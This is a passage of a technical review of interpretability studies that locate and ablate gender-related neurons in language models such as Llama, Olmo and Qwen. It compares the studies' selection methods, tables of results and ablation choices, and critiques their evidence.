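Some of the lost probability had nothing to do with gender. After prompts such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", Veloso and Schütze classified Olmo's ten most likely next tokens by part of speech. Removing only five neurons cut the number of personal pronouns among them from 308 to 130 and raised the number of base-form verbs from 232 to 344. The model had become less likely to predict a pronoun of any kind. This fits the token lists of neurons such as 5440 in Olmo-7B, which separates "him" from "he" rather than "she" from "he". A fall in the probability of "she" after an ablation therefore isn't enough to identify a gender neuron, because the odds of "she" against "he" have to change as well.

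### Rewriting sentences with one gender's neurons left on

You et al. asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form. During each rewrite, they masked the neurons for the other two categories and left those for the target category at their normal activations. They report that this typically involved less than 0.5% of a model's neurons, which would be up to about 2,300 in Llama.

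To measure the effect, they counted feminine, masculine and neutral words, using lists of between 112 and 139 terms. The figures below are percentages of all words written, before and after masking, on the larger dataset:

| Model and target | Feminine words | Masculine words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, feminine | 7.98 → 8.15 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 1.29 → 1.20 |
| Qwen, masculine | 0.16 → 0.13 | 5.91 → 5.93 | 1.43 → 1.31 |
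| Qwen, neutral | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 14.19 → 14.42 |
| Llama, feminine | 7.55 → 8.44 | 2.60 → 2.27 | 2.23 → 2.19 |
| Llama, masculine | 0.89 → 1.54 | 13.22 → 13.55 | 1.68 → 1.58 |
| Llama, neutral | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.43 → 0.41 | 22.44 → 22.13 |

The largest increase in target-gender words was in Llama's feminine rewrites, which gained about nine feminine words per thousand. Most of the other changes were tiny. In Llama's masculine rewrites, feminine words increased more than masculine ones, the opposite of what the masking should do. The paper prints this change as −0.65, but its before-and-after figures give +0.65.

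Small changes to the selection rule can also reverse the result, so it may well be noise. On the smaller dataset, the paper's chosen settings raised the share of feminine words by 0.07 points. Increasing one threshold from 0.08 to 0.10, with the others unchanged, lowered it by 0.10.

Human judges saw a clearer benefit from masking. Two annotators rated 200 outputs with masking and 200 without. On average, they judged that 97% of the rewrites with masking expressed only the target gender, compared with 86% without. They judged that slightly fewer rewrites kept the original meaning with masking (93%, compared with 96% without), but one annotator put the figure for masked outputs at 100% and the other at 86%.

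The paper's examples show how meaning can get lost. When asked for a masculine version of a sentence about a chairwoman announcing her decision, the masked model wrote "The man communicated his decision to the board", which gets the gender right but leaves out her job. In another example, a rescued child became a girl, although the instruction was presumably about the firefighter.

You et al. compare their neurons with those from two other selection methods, both of which caused larger unwanted changes. A comparison with random sets of the same size would be more informative, because masking up to a couple of thousand neurons might alter a model's wording whatever those neurons do. Without it, it is hard to say how much of the effect is specific to gender.

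### When the selection ignores the sign

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for neurons that react to a person's gender, race, religion, age or appearance. Their English prompts come in 70 pairs, such as "A man approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed" and the same text with "woman". For each neuron, they averaged the activation over each prompt and then took the size of the difference:

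$$\text{BiasScore}_k = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|\bar m^{(1)}_{k,p} - \bar m^{(2)}_{k,p}\right|$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs for one category, and the bars mean that a difference of −2 counts the same as one of 2.

Their headline figure is that Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49% of its measured capability after they zeroed at most 40 of its 131,072 neurons. In the runs behind this average, they zeroed 5 or 20 neurons selected for religion, age or race. They zeroed gender neurons only in Salamandra-2B, a model trained on a lot of Spanish text, and didn't test that model's general abilities afterwards.

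The figure is also less impressive than it sounds. On one of the five tests, which is multiple choice, Llama-3.2-1B scores 32% and guessing scores 25%, so a model that guessed every answer would still "retain" 78% of the original score. Zeroing 20 random neurons would probably also leave these scores almost unchanged. None of the tests covers gender facts, so they couldn't have detected the damage that Veloso and Schütze found.

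Zeroing neurons lowered bias in some cases and raised it in others. Martra and colleagues used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some of the questions don't contain enough information to answer. On those, Llama-3.2-1B's bias score for religion fell from 5.33% to 3.67% with five neurons zeroed, but rose to 6.67% with 40 zeroed. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing 20 neurons lowered the score from 6.00% to 1.50%. On the questions that do contain the answer, the same change moved the bias from 3.84% in favour of stereotypes to 1.67% against them.

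In the paper's gender example, Salamandra continued a Spanish sentence about a girl who wanted to be a pilot by writing that the adults pitied her. With five gender neurons zeroed, it wrote that the adults thought it was a great idea but couldn't imagine her flying. Zeroing gender neurons also shifted the model's bias score for religion, so these neurons weren't specific to gender.

Martra and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the missing sign. Suppose, for example, that two neurons both have an activation of 2 after "woman" and 0 after "man". The first promotes "she" and the second promotes "he", perhaps reducing the model's confidence. Both get a score of 2, but zeroing the first makes "she" less likely after "woman", while zeroing the second makes it more likely.

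They propose new prompt pairs in which it is known in advance which version produces the biased answer. For gender, token lists offer a cheaper solution. One could multiply the difference in activation by the neuron's contrast score:

$$\left(\bar m_k^{\text{woman}} - \bar m_k^{\text{man}}\right) G_k$$

With contrast scores of 1.6 and −1.6, the two invented neurons would have products of 3.2 and −3.2. The arbitrary sign of a gated neuron doesn't matter, because reversing its up and output vectors changes the sign of both factors and leaves the product the same. The product covers only direct effects, but most of the neurons that Martra and colleagues selected are in the last layer, where the only indirect effect is through the normalisation.

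### Early layers or late ones?

Token lists are easiest to read in late layers, and the neurons in *GKnow*'s published examples are in layers 23 to 31. You et al. select neurons by their activations and find most of them near the start of the model. Selecting by activation does not always lead to early layers, however. Martra et al. also use activations, and their strongest signal was in the final layer for every combination of model, language and category.

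| What the selection measures | Study | Where the selected neurons are |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in activation between feminine, masculine and neutral text, relative to its usual spread | You and colleagues | 41–91% in layers 0 to 5 |
| Raw difference in activation between paired prompts | Martra and colleagues | 38–94% of the top 200 in the last layer |
| Direct contribution to the predicted word | Yu and Ananiadou | Mostly deep layers |
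| Match with the attention neurons that contribute to the word | Yu and Ananiadou | Shallower layers |

Much of the disagreement between the two activation methods may come from units of measurement. Activations tend to be larger in later layers. In the "3+5=" example, the four neurons had normal activations of 0.09, 0.04, 3.79 and 8.43, in order of depth. Suppose an early neuron's activation differs by 0.1 between feminine and masculine text and usually varies by 0.05, while a late neuron's differs by 1 and usually varies by 4. The raw difference is ten times as large for the late neuron. Relative to the usual variation, it is eight times as large for the early one. (These last numbers are invented.)

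Martra and colleagues suggest that the gated design filters the signal. When they measured the gate and up values separately, the strongest neurons were spread over many layers, often peaking in the middle, while the product of the two was much more heavily concentrated in the final layers. But multiplying two quantities that both grow with depth would produce the same pattern without any filtering. Gender was the least concentrated of their five categories, and its top 50 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B came from 12 of the 16 layers.

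The early peak is also not universal in You and colleagues' results. On their smaller dataset, Llama had 41.1% of its selected neurons in the first six layers and 42.5% in the last six.

The remaining difference is real, because detecting "she" in the text is different from promoting it as the next word. But an early neuron that detects "she" and a late neuron that promotes it may be on the same path through the model, connected by attention, as in the chain that Yu and Ananiadou found for the nurse sentence. Switching off either neuron could then change the pronoun the model predicts, even if only the late neuron has a gendered token list.

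Yu and Ananiadou ranked the attention heads in Llama-7B by two measures and got mostly different top heads. On 2,000 of their test sentences, the 20 heads with the largest direct contributions were mostly in layers 15 to 31. The 20 heads whose removal most reduced the gender gap came from all over the model, and only four heads were on both lists.

Nobody has yet shown that the early and late gender neurons are connected in this way. This would be fairly easy to check, because the studies by Veloso and Schütze and by You and colleagues used two versions of the same Llama model. One could mask the early neurons in either version and see whether the late ones still fire after "sister".

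### When the rest of the model makes up the difference

A neuron can contribute to a prediction and still seem unimportant when it is removed. This can happen through redundancy, where other neurons were already promoting the same prediction, or through compensation, where later parts of the model change their behaviour in response to the removal.

The depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in late layers could compensate automatically. Suppose the residual stream leans 3 units towards "she" and later neurons always remove a third of the lean, leaving 2. If someone switches off a neuron that supplied 1.5 of the 3 units, the later neurons remove only 0.5 of the remaining 1.5, leaving 1. The final lean falls by 1 unit instead of 1.5, so the ablation understates what the neuron added. (The numbers are invented.)

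Martra and colleagues found that neuron 166 in layer 15 of Llama-3.2-1B had the highest score for religion, 32% above the next neuron. Zeroing it alone changed the overall bias scores by only about 0.1 points, and five of nine test prompts got the same continuation as before. They believe the rest of the circuit compensates for the loss.

That can't be strictly right. Layer 15 is the model's last, so no later layer can respond, and the other neurons in the layer don't receive this neuron's output. The neuron may be redundant, or it may react strongly to religion but mostly promote tokens that were never likely to come next. Its token list would help decide between these explanations and, because the neuron is in the last layer, would predict the effect of the ablation almost exactly.

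For neurons in earlier layers, one can measure compensation by comparing the change the token projection predicts with the actual change. If removing a neuron is predicted to lower the score of "she" relative to "he" by 1 but lowers it by only 0.3, later layers have made up the other 0.7. Removing several similar neurons together deals with redundancy, but larger groups make it harder to tell what each neuron did.

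### Zero is not always "off"

For some neurons, zero is a very unusual activation value, so setting them to zero does more than remove the information they carry. The general neurons in Llama-7B are an extreme case. Their activations at the start token are always the same, and the later layers were trained with that constant input present. Setting these activations to zero makes arithmetic collapse, even though a constant can't carry any information about the sum. Replacing each activation with its average at that position would change nothing, because the average is the same constant.

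The usual alternative is to replace an activation with its average over many texts. Veloso and Schütze tried this with the same top 50 neurons. These are the expected answer's shares, in per cent:

| Model and prompts | Normal | Set to zero | Set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotypes | 67.7 | 47.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama, facts | 91.5 | 79.9 | 88.2 |
| Olmo, stereotypes | 63.7 | 56.3 | 49.8 |
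| Olmo, facts | 90.1 | 82.8 | 57.5 |

Replacing neurons' activations with their averages did much less harm than setting them to zero in Llama, but much more in Olmo. Olmo lost 33 points on factual answers with averages and 7 with zeros, yet many papers mention the choice of method only in passing. Averages can do more harm because they activate a neuron where it would normally be inactive, or reverse the direction of its effect. Veloso and Schütze point out that both methods can put the model in a state that never occurred during training.

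Copying the activation from a matched sentence, as in causal mediation analysis, at least uses a value that the neuron actually takes. It can also be a stronger test than zeroing. Neuron 6938 in layer 14 of Llama-7B, which promotes masculine words when its activation is positive, has an activation of −0.06 in "The nurse is a" and 0.18 in "The guard is a". Zeroing it in the nurse sentence raises the activation by only 0.06, while copying the value from the guard sentence raises it by 0.24.
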